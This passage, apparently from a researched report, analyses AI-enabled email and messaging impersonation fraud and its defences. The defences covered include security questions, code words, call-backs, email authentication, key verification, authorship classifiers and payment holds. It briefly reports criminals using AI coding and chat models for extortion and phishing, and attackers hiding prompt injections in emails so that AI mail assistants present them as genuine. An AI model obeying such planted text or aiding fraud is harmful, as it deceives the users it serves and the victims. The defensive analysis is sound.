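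### Threat reports and loss figures

AI companies can see more of what criminals ask their models to do, and they publish some of it. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations. The model analysed stolen financial data to help set the ransoms and wrote threatening demands for each victim. Although the model read stolen records, the extortionist had no reason to pose as anyone's colleague.

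In January 2025, Google reported that APT42, a hacking group linked to the Iranian government, had used the company's Gemini model for phishing and to research defence experts and organisations. This was closer to ordinary spear phishing, since such research uses public facts. A month later, OpenAI described banning accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that translated and wrote messages for romance and investment scams. That matches what the former scam workers told Gressel and colleagues. None of these three cases involved a model using someone's stolen messages to impersonate them.

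Such reports can miss the archive-based attack even when the company's own model is used in it. In EvilTokens, OpenAI's model translates emails, and a request to translate an invoice looks the same whether or not the mailbox is stolen. Llama models judge which victims are worth defrauding, and Meta can't monitor that use because others can run the models themselves.

American police statistics include the amounts lost but little about the method. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time in 25 years. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, out of more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million,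 FBI reports for 2025* gives figures for particular kinds of fraud.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

The 1% figure for business email compromise includes only complaints that mentioned AI, so it doesn't measure how often attackers used AI. Someone who saw a fake video of a celebrity promoting an investment may well mention AI, whereas an accounts clerk who paid a false invoice can't tell who or what wrote the email. This could explain why the share is so much lower for email fraud, and PPC Land considers the overall figure almost certainly too low. Some victims may also make the opposite error and blame AI for a fraud that a person typed.

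Even an accurate figure for the share of frauds involving AI would not show how often archive-based fraud occurs. A criminal can commit business email compromise with a lookalike address and a guess, and can use a model just to correct the grammar of a message that contains no history. Measuring archive-based fraud requires knowing the share of frauds in which the criminal had the victim's messages and a model used them to choose the timing, request or wording. Neither the FBI's figures nor Microsoft's count of attacks separates these cases.

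Attacks that draw on a stolen archive have worked in a demonstration, and criminals have been able to buy tools for them since at least 2026, but their frequency is unknown. Microsoft observed that most business email compromise in early 2026 was generic, which suggests that these attacks were then a small share of the total. Even so, if one in a thousand of the 10.7 million attacks that Microsoft counted had used a stolen archive, there would have been about 10,700 of them in three months.

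## Checks that people can make: questions, code words and calling back

A message from a stolen account can have the right address, history and tone, so reading it more carefully may not help. The recipient can ask the sender for something a thief would not know, or contact the person another way. Websites used such questions with millions of people long before language models could write a convincing email, asking for a mother's maiden name or a first pet's name before resetting a password.

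### How personal questions stopped being proof

In 2009, the four most popular webmail services (AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) all relied on personal questions to reset passwords. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, had people answer these questions and then asked their acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. Memex's blog post *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* reports that the study had 130 participants and that people they did trust guessed 28%. The participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

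After six months, account owners gave the right answer about 80% of the time and untrusted acquaintances 17%, so a right answer was only about 4.7 times as common from the owner. For a trusted friend the ratio was 2.9, and a former partner would probably do at least as well. Harder questions did not solve the problem, because people were less likely to choose them and less likely to remember the answers, according to a passage from the research quoted in Dark Reading's *Study*.

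Strangers could guess too. Trying the most popular answers worked for 13% of the questions within five attempts, partly because the participants lived in the same area. The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) reports a broader estimate by Joseph Bonneau of Cambridge and two colleagues, who used 270 million names from Facebook to put the chance of guessing an answer such as a maiden name at one in 80 within three tries. At those odds, a thief would probably fail to get into one particular account, but would get into about 12 by trying 1,000. Someone targeting a particular victim can research the answer instead. Bonneau (2010), in *What’s in a Name?*, cites a study that found 30% of mothers' maiden names in marriage and birth records.

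Google then examined its own records, including hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million account recovery attempts. *Secrets, lies, and account recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) concluded that questions both secure and memorable are "next to impossible" to find. According to *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), which describes the same work, a single guess, "pizza", had a 19.7% chance of matching an English speaker's favourite food. A frequent flyer number is much harder to guess, but only 9% of users could recall the one they had given. Overall, 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not produce their own answer when they needed it, whereas more than 80% could enter a code that Google sent by text message.

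Of the users who admitted giving a false answer, 37% had wanted to make it harder to guess. But people tended to choose the same false answers, which made guessing easier.

Requiring a second security question keeps out more guessers, but also more owners. Users remembered their city of birth 79% of the time and their father's middle name 74% of the time. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of getting the first right and a 14.6% chance of getting the second. Bursztein and Caron estimate that requiring both would cut the attacker's chance to 1% and the owner's to 59%. These figures are the separate rates multiplied together, so they assume that knowing one answer doesn't help with the other. That is reasonable for someone who is guessing, but a thief with the victim's family tree would get both right every time, and so would pass more often than the owner. Arnaud du Tilh likewise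 answered questions about Martin Guerre's past better than Guerre himself did.

NIST, the US standards institute, stopped accepting security questions as a way to log in when it revised its guidelines in 2017. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret". Few people would tell strangers the name of their first school, but plenty of others know it. The current rules, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), forbid services to verify people's identity by testing what they know about themselves. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also forbids services to prompt people to use security questions when choosing a password.

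NIST still allows these questions as part of a fraud-detection programme. That makes some sense if a wrong answer leads only to a closer look. But if four in ten genuine users get the answer wrong, staff will spend much of their time checking honest people.

### Help desks that still asked

Staff on the telephone may go on accepting personal details as proof of identity after websites have stopped. In July 2025, Rob Elsey, the chief digital information officer of the British retailer Co-op, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that intruders had posed as an employee and got that person's account reset by answering several security questions (*Oral evidence*, 2025). They began to misuse the account about an hour later, on 25 April.

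Co-op's defences detected the intrusion within minutes, and the company stopped the intruders before they could install ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. But the intruders had already copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, the sort of information another help desk might ask for. Elsey didn't tell the committee which questions the intruders had answered or how they knew the answers.

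Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, suffered an attack the same month that also involved impersonation, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The earlier *M&S, Co-op Cyberattackers Duped IT Help Desks into Resetting Passwords* (Claims Journal, 2025) attributes both break-ins to callers who persuaded help desks to reset passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised all companies to review their help-desk procedures.

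Help desks can also give criminals control of the second login check, which is meant to protect an account when its password leaks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned about Scattered Spider, a criminal group whose members posed as employees. They persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords and move the employees' second login check to a device the criminals held.

The security company ReliaQuest investigated an October 2024 case in which a caller persuaded one help-desk worker to reset a finance chief's password and another to reset the login check. The help desk had procedures for such requests but did not follow them. ReliaQuest recommends that a second person approve any reset of an executive's account, which is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on how convincing the caller sounds.

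Callers did all this by sounding confident and knowing some facts about an employee. Heiding and colleagues' tool could research a person and write to them for about four cents, so gathering such facts is no longer much of an obstacle.

### The book at Ferrari

A personal question can still work if the recipient makes it up on the spot. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture. In a phone call that followed, a caller convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent said he was using a new number for confidentiality and that the deal required a currency transaction.

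Lepido (2024) reports in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that the executive noticed slight mechanical intonations. The executive apologised, said it was necessary to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

The question worked partly because the executive chose it during the call. Websites ask everybody the same few questions, so thieves can collect the answers in advance. Vigna's public biography would not have revealed the title, and there are too many books to guess from. The real Vigna would almost certainly have remembered a book he had recommended that week, whereas somebody may have forgotten what they typed into a form years ago. A phone call also leaves little time for research, while an impostor in a text chat can take ten minutes to answer without seeming odd.

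Suppose, using invented figures, that the real Vigna would name the book 95% of the time and an impostor 0.1% of the time. A right answer would then be 950 times as likely from Vigna as from an impostor, and a wrong answer about 20 times as likely from an impostor as from Vigna.

Those figures would change if the recommendation had been in writing, because anyone who had read the message could have answered. Lepido doesn't report whether it was in writing. The fraudsters used a new number, which suggests that they had not got into Vigna's own account.

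MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing a potentially major loss. But the executive was suspicious before asking it and might have refused anyway. In Levine's theory, most people who receive a smooth call never become suspicious, so they have no reason to ask. Lepido's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. Companies have little reason to publicise a question that failed to stop a fraud, so one success doesn't show how often such questions work.

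### Which answers a thief can find

How well a question tests identity depends on who can find the answer. The table compares three attackers. A stranger has only public information, someone with an old archive has a copy of past messages, and someone who currently controls an account can also read and send new ones.

| Kind of answer | Stranger | Holder of an old archive | Live controller of the account |
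|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact, such as a mother's maiden name | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |
| Fact in the message archive, such as last year's hotel | Must guess | Can find it | Can find it |
| Shared memory never written down, such as what a waiter spilled | Must guess | Must guess | Must guess, or get it from someone who was there |
| Live fact, such as who is in the room now | Must guess | Must guess | May find it in today's messages |
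| Pre-agreed secret, such as a code word | Must guess | Must guess, unless someone typed it | Must guess, unless someone typed it |

Whoever is controlling the stolen account can also use it to message other people, so a friend who was at the dinner might innocently supply the story about the waiter. Getting the answer this way takes time, which is one more reason to ask the question aloud.

People may also be wrong about which memories nobody wrote down. Someone at a shared dinner may have described it to another friend in a message the next morning, and captions on holiday photographs record many details. The best memories to ask about are small things that were never worth reporting, but people forget these first. The real friend may have forgotten, so a wrong answer does not prove fraud.

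The wording of the question also matters. An impostor who is asked "Do you remember the waiter in Lisbon?" learns that there was a waiter and a trip to Lisbon, and only has to agree. "What went wrong at dinner on our last night?" gives away much less. The first kind of question is tempting because friends ordinarily talk about shared memories that way.

Judges in the Princeton experiment caught models by asking about the present, but such questions are useful only if the person asking can check the reply. A mother who gets a reply from her son's account that he is alone in a hotel room learns little unless she already knows where he is.

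### Code words

A code word is an answer that people make up to prove who they are, so nobody can work it out from the facts of their lives. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning dated 3 December, advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identity.

Suppose a family picks two words at random from a list of 2,048. The number of possible phrases is

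2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304

so a single guess has about a 1 in 4 million chance of being right. Three guesses have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance. If a personal question has 20 equally plausible answers, such as the restaurants in a small town, an impostor with three guesses succeeds 3/20, or 15%, of the time.

Real answers are not equally popular, and an attacker with t tries should name the t most common ones. The chance of success is then

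p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ

where p₁ is the share of people who give the most common answer, p₂ the share who give the next, and so on. "Pizza" alone, at 19.7%, beats three guesses among 20 equally likely restaurants. The one in 80 that Bonneau and colleagues estimated for names is much better than 15%, but an impostor is still about 17,000 times more likely to guess a name in three tries than the random phrase.

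The arithmetic works only if the family picks the words at random. If it chooses its dog's name and its old street, the code has the same weakness as a personal question. The users who gave Google false answers show how predictable people can be when they try to choose something hard to guess.

Typing the code phrase into a chat even once can make it useless. Suppose relatives remember it 80% of the time. While it has only ever been spoken at home, a relative is about 3.4 million times as likely to give it correctly as a stranger who guesses. If somebody then texts it to an uncle who forgot it, and 1% of impostors have a copy of that conversation, they can look the phrase up, and the ratio falls to 0.80/0.01, or about 80. When a request for money comes from the uncle's own stolen account, the attacker can search the chat for the phrase, so a correct answer is no evidence that the uncle sent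 the request.

Relatives may also type the phrase to prove who they are, which leaves a copy for anyone who later gets into the account. Saying it to a caller can be just as bad, because the caller may be the impostor. The person in doubt should therefore ask for the phrase and never offer it. NIST requires services that issue printed lists of login codes to accept each code only once, and a family could likewise choose a new phrase in person after each use.

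The FBI's notice has no advice on choosing a phrase or keeping it out of messages, and no figures on how many families have one. Schechter and colleagues' results are a rough guide to how well people would remember a phrase. If each of four relatives had a 20% chance of forgetting it within six months, independently of the others, the chance that at least one had forgotten would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Practising could lower that figure, but it could also be higher, since the phrase may go unused for years before it is needed in an emergency.

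How a family responds to a wrong answer probably matters more than how many people forget the code word. An impostor can pose as a frightened daughter who can't remember it, and the parent may well pay anyway. The family needs to agree beforehand on another check, and the simplest is to call the daughter back on her usual number.

### Calling back

Checking through a separate channel doesn't depend on anybody's memory. If a caller claims to be from a bank or another organisation, the FBI advises hanging up, looking up the organisation's number and ringing it. The same procedure works with friends, as it did for Félix's partner in Malaga.

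The recipient of a suspicious message has to choose how to check it. A reply to a suspicious email goes to whoever controls the mailbox. In Ho and colleagues' study, attackers reassured people who asked whether a message was real. A video call is no safer if the fraudsters are on the other end. Lepido mentions an unnamed multinational that lost HK$200 million ($26 million) after fraudsters faked its finance chief and others on a video call.

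Calling back costs little compared with a large payment. In the formula from the game between mimics and targets, a check is worthwhile when the chance of forgery exceeds c/(dL), where c is the cost of the check, d is the chance that it catches a forgery and L is the loss. At the average US wage used earlier, $34.55 an hour, ten minutes of a clerk's time costs $5.76. If a call catches 90% of forgeries, the thresholds are as follows.

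| Payment at risk | Call if the chance of forgery is above |
|---|---|
| $200 | 3.2% |
| $10,000 | 0.064% |
| $247,500 | 0.0026% |

The last payment is the transfer from Barracuda's exercise. Even in the invented office where the chief executive really did change bank details every month, the chance that a request was forged was about 0.4%, or 160 times the threshold, so the clerk should call about every such request. But a clerk who handled forty invoices a day and called about each one would spend six hours and forty minutes on the phone, mostly over small sums to suppliers whose details had not changed. It makes more sense to call only for new payees, changed bank details and unusually large amounts.

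The formula leaves out the awkwardness of checking up on a boss, which may deter a clerk more than the ten minutes do. A company can reduce that awkwardness by requiring the call, so that nobody takes it as an accusation.

The call also has to confirm the invoice's details. NIST used to let people approve a login by comparing a code on two screens, but no longer accepts this because they might press "approve" without comparing the codes. Asking "Did you send me an invoice?" has the same weakness, since the supplier may have sent a real one that morning and say yes without checking that the clerk has the same one. The clerk should read out the amount and the account number or, better, ask the supplier to read them out.

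Calling back fails when the attacker also controls the second channel. If this happens in a share b of attacks, calling back can catch at most 1 − b of them, however carefully people do it. Channels that look separate may depend on the same login. In ReliaQuest's case, the finance chief's login opened every work application assigned to that account, and the intruders later sent their ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an administrator's account. A colleague who used Teams to check an email from that administrator would have been messaging the intruders.

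Phone numbers can also be stolen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes criminals who persuaded mobile carriers to transfer a victim's number to a SIM card the criminals held. A relative who then calls the number they saved years ago reaches the thief. For reasons like this, NIST restricts the use of the phone network for login checks and advises services to look for a recent change of SIM card or carrier before sending a code. It does not allow email for these checks.

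Most people can't tell before calling a friend whether a thief has taken over the friend's number, so the call itself may need a code word or a question about something nobody wrote down, such as what a waiter once spilled. It is worth both calling and asking because taking over the number doesn't reveal the answer, and reading ten years of messages doesn't let a thief receive the friend's calls. Some cryptographic checks can also reveal that a contact has changed devices.

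### Teaching people to spot fakes

In its notice, the FBI also tells people to look for distorted hands in pictures and to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice. Many employers give similar lessons about email, assuming that staff can learn to recognise a forgery.

Grant Ho, who led the study of lateral phishing, and colleagues tested such lessons at UC San Diego Health and published the results in 2025. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked saw one of several kinds of training page, except a control group, which saw none. The trained groups failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

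About three quarters of people spent a minute or less on the training page. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but they were probably more careful to begin with, since they could have closed the lesson.

The email's topic made a much larger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. This fits the Phish Scale's emphasis on how well a message matches the recipient's work.

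Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 points is worth having if it is free, but it hardly protects an organisation when an attacker needs only one click to get in. Suppose that each of 50 people has a 10% chance of clicking, and that training lowers this to 8.3%. The chance that at least one of them clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%.

The trial measured clicks on links, so it doesn't show whether staff could learn to call a supplier before changing its bank details. That is easier to teach, because a new account number is enough to require a call, whether or not the clerk notices anything wrong with the message. But the help desk in ReliaQuest's case had a procedure too, and its staff skipped it for a persuasive caller. A payment program that blocks new bank details until a second employee has recorded the call would make the step much harder to skip.

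## Checks that systems can make: keys, authorship and access to messages

A persuasive caller can talk a clerk out of following a procedure, but software applies its checks to every message. Mail servers and chat apps already verify where messages come from, and researchers have tried to verify who wrote them. But the servers and apps verify only an internet domain or an encryption key, and an intruder in a friend's account can usually use both.

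### What an email check proves

In 2005, the Indiana researchers could put any student's address on an email because mail servers did not check it. Three standards, including SPF and DKIM, now make that harder. Under SPF, an organisation publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. Under DKIM, its servers sign each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key the organisation has published. But a message can pass either test for one domain while showing the reader a different one.

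*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, in its current version (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the sender's address. The organisation that owns the sender's domain also publishes what it would like receivers to do with messages that fail, such as rejecting them. Receivers don't have to comply, and some legitimate messages fail.

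A DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. DMARC does not check the name displayed beside the address, so it would not detect an executive's name next to a stranger's address, as in the million invoice emails of August 2026. It doesn't cover lookalike domains either, and a criminal who registers one can publish a valid DMARC record for it. An email from a taken-over account passes because it comes from the organisation's servers, as the forged request in Barracuda's exercise did.

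### Keys that identify a device

Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage encrypt messages so that only the two people's devices can read them. Each device has a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which other people's devices use to encrypt messages to it. A device gets its contacts' public keys from a directory that the messaging service runs. As The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023) explains, somebody who compromised the directory might be able to intercept a conversation by handing out their own public key in place of a contact's.

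Signal gives each pair of contacts a safety number, which the two can compare by scanning a code in person or reading the digits out on a call. If the numbers match, nobody is sitting between them. But the number "does not verify anyone's identity", Signal warns in Signal's *What is a safety number?*

Newer checks do the comparison automatically through key transparency, in which the service publishes its key directory in a form that outsiders can audit. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes Contact Key Verification, which detects when the directory shows a person's friends different keys from those it shows the person. It warns users only when something unexpected happens. WhatsApp has a similar system called Auditable Key Directory. Signal has one too, but its *What is Automatic Key Verification?* states that the system does not prevent impersonation or account compromise.

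Keys do help against one kind of account takeover. A thief who moves a victim's phone number to another phone and registers the chat app there will normally create new keys, which alerts the victim's contacts. But keys also change when people replace a phone or reinstall the app. According to Signal's *Safety number updates*, users who checked contacts against out-of-date keys first thought someone was intercepting their messages, and eventually decided that the whole method was unreliable.

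In an invented example, a friend changes keys innocently once every three years, and a thief takes over the number once in a thousand years. By the formula used for Barracuda's finance team, v / (v + r), an alert then has a 0.3% chance of indicating theft. Suppose also that the thief always asks for money within a day, and that the real friend does so after one phone change in 500. An alert followed by such a request has a 60% chance of indicating theft. The alert is therefore weak evidence by itself and much stronger evidence when followed by a request, but the recipient has to connect the two.

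A thief who uses the friend's own unlocked phone sets off no alert, because the keys haven't changed.

### Protecting the account itself

None of these checks identifies the person typing, so keeping intruders out of the account matters more. A passkey is a login method in which the user's device holds a private key for each website and uses it to sign a random challenge from the site. The browser uses the key only at the web address it belongs to, and the user has nothing to type or read out. Passkeys would have protected the Indiana students who typed their passwords into a site with the wrong address, because their browsers would have found no key for that address.

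Hardware security keys, small devices that plug into a computer or tap against a phone, can work the same way. Apple let users add them to their accounts as one of two login factors, according to MacRumors' *Apple Previews New iMessage and Apple ID Security Features Coming in 2023* (2022). Signal advises users to turn on registration lock, which requires a PIN before anyone can register the number on another phone. Meta has also announced WhatsApp alerts about suspicious requests to link a new device, according to Ammon News' *Meta rolls out new scam detection tools to Facebook, WhatsApp, and Messenger*.

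A passkey does not help if a help desk replaces it for an impostor, or if the user approves the attacker's login on the genuine site. It also would not have stopped the intruders in Spain, who got in through out-of-date software. None of the phishing trials described earlier compared passkeys with passwords, so the case for passkeys here is based on how they work, but it is a strong one because people can't give away a secret they never see.

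### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Whoever says a code word first may be giving it to an impostor. *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging* (Alexander and Goldberg, 2007) solved this problem for OTR, a plug-in that encrypts instant messages. OTR had asked users to compare key fingerprints, which confused people who didn't know what a fingerprint was. Alexander and Goldberg let them use something they both already knew instead, such as where they first met.

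The solution, the socialist millionaires' protocol, is named after a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know whether they are equally rich without revealing their wealth. Alice and Bob each type an answer, which the software turns into a number, x for Alice and y for Bob. The software then works with remainders after division by a very large prime. In this arithmetic, raising a number to a power is easy, but recovering the power is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. Both sides start from a public number, g₁.

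1. Alice picks random numbers a₂ and a₃, and Bob picks b₂ and b₃. They send each other g₁ raised to each of these, which lets both compute g₂ = g₁^(a₂b₂) and g₃ = g₁^(a₃b₃).
2. Alice picks another random number, a, and sends P_A = g₃^a and Q_A = g₁^a × g₂^x. The random number hides x. Bob sends P_B and Q_B, made in the same way from b and y.
3. Alice raises Q_A/Q_B to the power a₃ and sends the result, and Bob does the same with b₃. Each raises the number they receive to their own power, so both get R = (Q_A/Q_B)^(a₃b₃).
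4. Working through the powers gives R = (P_A/P_B) × g₂^(a₃b₃(x − y)). If x equals y, the last factor is 1 and R equals P_A/P_B. Otherwise R looks like a random number.

As an example with small numbers, let the prime be 23 and g₁ be 2. If a₂, a₃ and a are 3, 2 and 5, and b₂, b₃ and b are 5, 3 and 9, then g₂ is 16, g₃ is 18, P_A is 3 and P_B is 12. P_A/P_B is 6, because 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Suppose Alice's answer is 8. If Bob's is also 8, R is 6, which equals P_A/P_B. If Bob's is 3, R is 3, and they learn only that their answers differ.

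Goldberg explained it more simply in a message quoted in *What type of encryption?* (Maxwell, 2006). Both sides compute r^(x − y), where r is a random number neither of them learns, and check whether the result is 1.

Each message also carries a proof that the sender followed the rules. An impostor can't pass Alice's messages on to the real Bob and wait for a match, because the software mixes both parties' key fingerprints into the numbers it compares. The impostor therefore gets one guess per run, and a wrong guess shows up as a failure, so even a common English word is acceptable as a secret.

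Alexander and Goldberg advise against sending the secret over the internet. If friends can't agree on one in person, Alice can send a hint, for example that the secret is the name of the film they watched last week. An attack works only if the attacker knows the answer. In 2007 it seemed that only somebody close to Alice would know it, but a thief with the chat log can now search it for the film. The two answers then match and the check passes, because both people do know the secret.

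The cryptography guarantees that nobody learns the secret from the comparison, but it can't keep something secret if the friends have already written it down. Friends can avoid this problem by agreeing on a phrase in person and never typing it into a chat. The protocol lets them reuse the phrase without exposing it.

A thief at the friend's own computer could also get round the check without answering anything. Stedman, Yoshida and Goldberg (2008) explain in *A User Study of Off-the-Record Messaging* that once two people's software had verified each other's keys, it authenticated later conversations automatically.

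Stedman and colleagues watched four pairs of friends, all students, use the plug-in while thinking aloud. They found flaws that could confuse users, make the program unusable or reduce its security. The mathematics has a proof, but the little evidence on whether ordinary people can use the plug-in well is not encouraging.

### Classifiers that learn one person's writing

An authorship classifier could in principle detect an intruder who has the right account, the right keys and the whole archive. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, trained a separate classifier for each of two Enron employees, using 369 emails by each. The study covered only two employees because Dube removed the headers and quoted replies by hand.

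The better of the two designs was a small neural network that reads emails character by character. It learned to separate an employee's emails from three other sets. The first contained GPT-4 rewrites of that employee's emails in the tone of the *New York Times*, the second contained emails by 11 other Enron senders, and the third combined both with 279 fraudulent business emails. Dube held back a fifth of the emails for testing.

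| Employee | Compared with | Accuracy | Genuine emails wrongly flagged | Other emails missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 rewrites | 96.6% | 2 of 62 | 3 of 86 |
| First | Other senders | 98.6% | 2 of 62 | 0 of 86 |
| First | Mixture | 98.9% | 3 of 73 | 0 of 205 |
| Second | Mixture | 98.6% | 4 of 73 | 0 of 205 |

Dube reports 98.9% for the second row, but the counts give 98.6%.

The results are good for so little data, and the method needs little computing power. Training on 1,108 emails took just under 11 minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. The observed false-alarm rate, 4 of 73, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 13%.

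The forgeries were also easy to detect. Nobody tried to write like the employee, and the rewrites were longer and more formal. A simpler word-counting classifier that Dube also tested detected them partly by words like "Dear" and "Sincerely", where the employee wrote "Thanks" and "FYI". The other senders presumably wrote about different business too, so the classifier may have learned topics as well as style. Dube leaves deliberate imitation to future work. The authorship tests described earlier rejected most prompted imitations, though they had more text to analyze.

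### A thousand false alarms per catch

Even an accurate classifier is hard to use when forgeries are rare. Suppose that one message in 100,000 is forged, and that the classifier catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. Ten million messages then contain 100 forgeries, of which it catches 95. It also flags about 100,000 genuine messages, or roughly 1,050 for each catch. In general,

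false alarms per catch = f(1 − π) / (dπ)

where π is the share of messages that are forged, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 11 |
| 95% | 1% | 1,050 |
| 100% | 3.2% (Dube's lowest) | 3,200 |
| 100% | 5.5% (Dube's highest) | 5,500 |

Raising detection to 100% barely helps, while cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 helps a great deal. The assumption that attacks are rare is realistic, since about one email in 59,000 in Ho and colleagues' collection was lateral phishing.

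Checking 1,050 false alarms at two minutes each would take 35 hours and cost about $1,200 at the average US wage used earlier. That would be worth paying to stop a $247,500 transfer. But most forgeries would have failed anyway, and a reviewer who has just approved a thousand honest messages is likely to approve a forged one too.

The classifier does much better on a narrower set of messages. Suppose that all 100 forgeries ask for changed bank details, as do 5,000 of the ten million genuine messages. If the classifier is run only on these 5,100 messages, it catches 95 forgeries and raises about 50 false alarms. But the company hardly needs a classifier for so few messages, because it could check them all by phone. At ten minutes each, the calls would cost about $29,000. If they catch 90% of the forgeries, they would stop 90, at about $330 per forgery.

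### When honest people use writing assistants

Dube had GPT-4 rewrite an employee's own emails, keeping the content and changing only the style. The classifier flagged 83 of the 86 rewrites (96.5%) as not written by the employee, which was the correct result in the experiment. But many people now ask an assistant to rewrite their own drafts this way, and flagging those emails in an office would be a false alarm.

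If the employee had polished one genuine email in ten this way, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 3.2% to about 13%. Light corrections would raise the rate less than a full rewrite in a newspaper's tone. Retraining the classifier on polished emails would also lower the rate, but would make the classifier more likely to accept an intruder who used the same assistant.

In Barracuda's exercise, the assistant drafted the forged message from the employee's mailbox. A real request that the employee had asked it to draft could have looked much the same. As more people send messages drafted by assistants, writing style becomes weaker evidence of whether a particular person wrote a message.

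### Filters that judge the request

A filter can instead look at what a message asks for. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a case from the security company Proofpoint in which one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same firm. Each message came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different words, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one conversation, the invitation came 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m.

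Filters that compare a message with the sender's past behaviour failed because every sender was new to the recipient. Filters that look for repeated text failed too. Proofpoint concludes that software should assess what the sender is trying to get the recipient to do.

This makes sense, but Proofpoint sells email security, and one campaign doesn't show how often such a filter is right. The request each agent received was also ordinary, since estate agents hear from strangers all day. The pattern was visible only with access to all thirty conversations, such as the firm's mail system has. A father who gets one message from his daughter's account doesn't have that access, but he may notice, as the Spanish boyfriend did, that she never asks for money.

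Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that attackers also hide text in emails to make AI mail assistants present those emails as genuine or urgent. An assistant's summary of a message therefore does not replace checking the message through a separate channel.

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp began rolling out its own scam filter in December 2026, after a limited trial announced in August. *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an optional feature called Scam Alert, which starts in countries where English is widely spoken. Scam Alert runs a small model on the phone, trained on patterns from scam conversations that users reported. If a message resembles those patterns, the app pauses the chat and tells the recipient where the sender is writing from and whether they share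 any groups. The recipient can then block, report or trust the sender.

The model never sends messages to WhatsApp. Meta (2026), WhatsApp's owner, records every version in a public log and publishes the model so that researchers can test it. Scammers can presumably test their messages on it too.

Scam Alert checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts. Strangers send a larger share of scams than friends do, so this should mean fewer false alarms for each scam caught. It may help against an impostor who poses as a relative with a new number. But it would not have checked any of the WhatsApp requests in Singapore, Malaga or Kocaeli that came from accounts the victims had saved as contacts. A stranger may also avoid the checks by waiting until the victim saves the number or marks the chat as trusted, which permanently turns off warnings in that chat.

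Meta has published no accuracy figures. WhatsApp receives approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and what users did next, and Meta uses these to estimate false alarms. But a victim who believes the scammer and marks the chat as trusted would look the same in the totals as a user correcting a mistake, and scams that trigger no warning don't appear in them. Researchers could measure accuracy better by running the published model on a set of known scams and honest messages.

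### Holding payments

A payment system can make the request harder to carry out, whoever wrote it. According to Mascellino, Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. The losses are large enough to justify this. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, according to The Hacker News, and losses averaged roughly $123,000 per complaint, although a few huge cases probably raise that average a lot.

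A second approver adds less protection than it seems to if both people read the same email. Suppose each would spot a forged request 60% of the time. If they judge independently, 16% of forgeries get past both. If the second goes along with the first 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, 35% get through. So the second person should do a different check, such as calling the supplier while the first compares the invoice with the order.

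Another control is a hold, a fixed delay before the company pays into a new account. It gives the real account owner time to notice the intrusion. If half of intrusions were discovered within a day, and half of the rest within each further day, a three-day hold would stop 87.5% of the fraudulent payments. These rates are invented for illustration. Delaying $10,000 for three days at 8% annual interest costs about $6.60, not much more than a phone call. A hold also makes urgent requests less effective, because the clerk can't shorten the delay.

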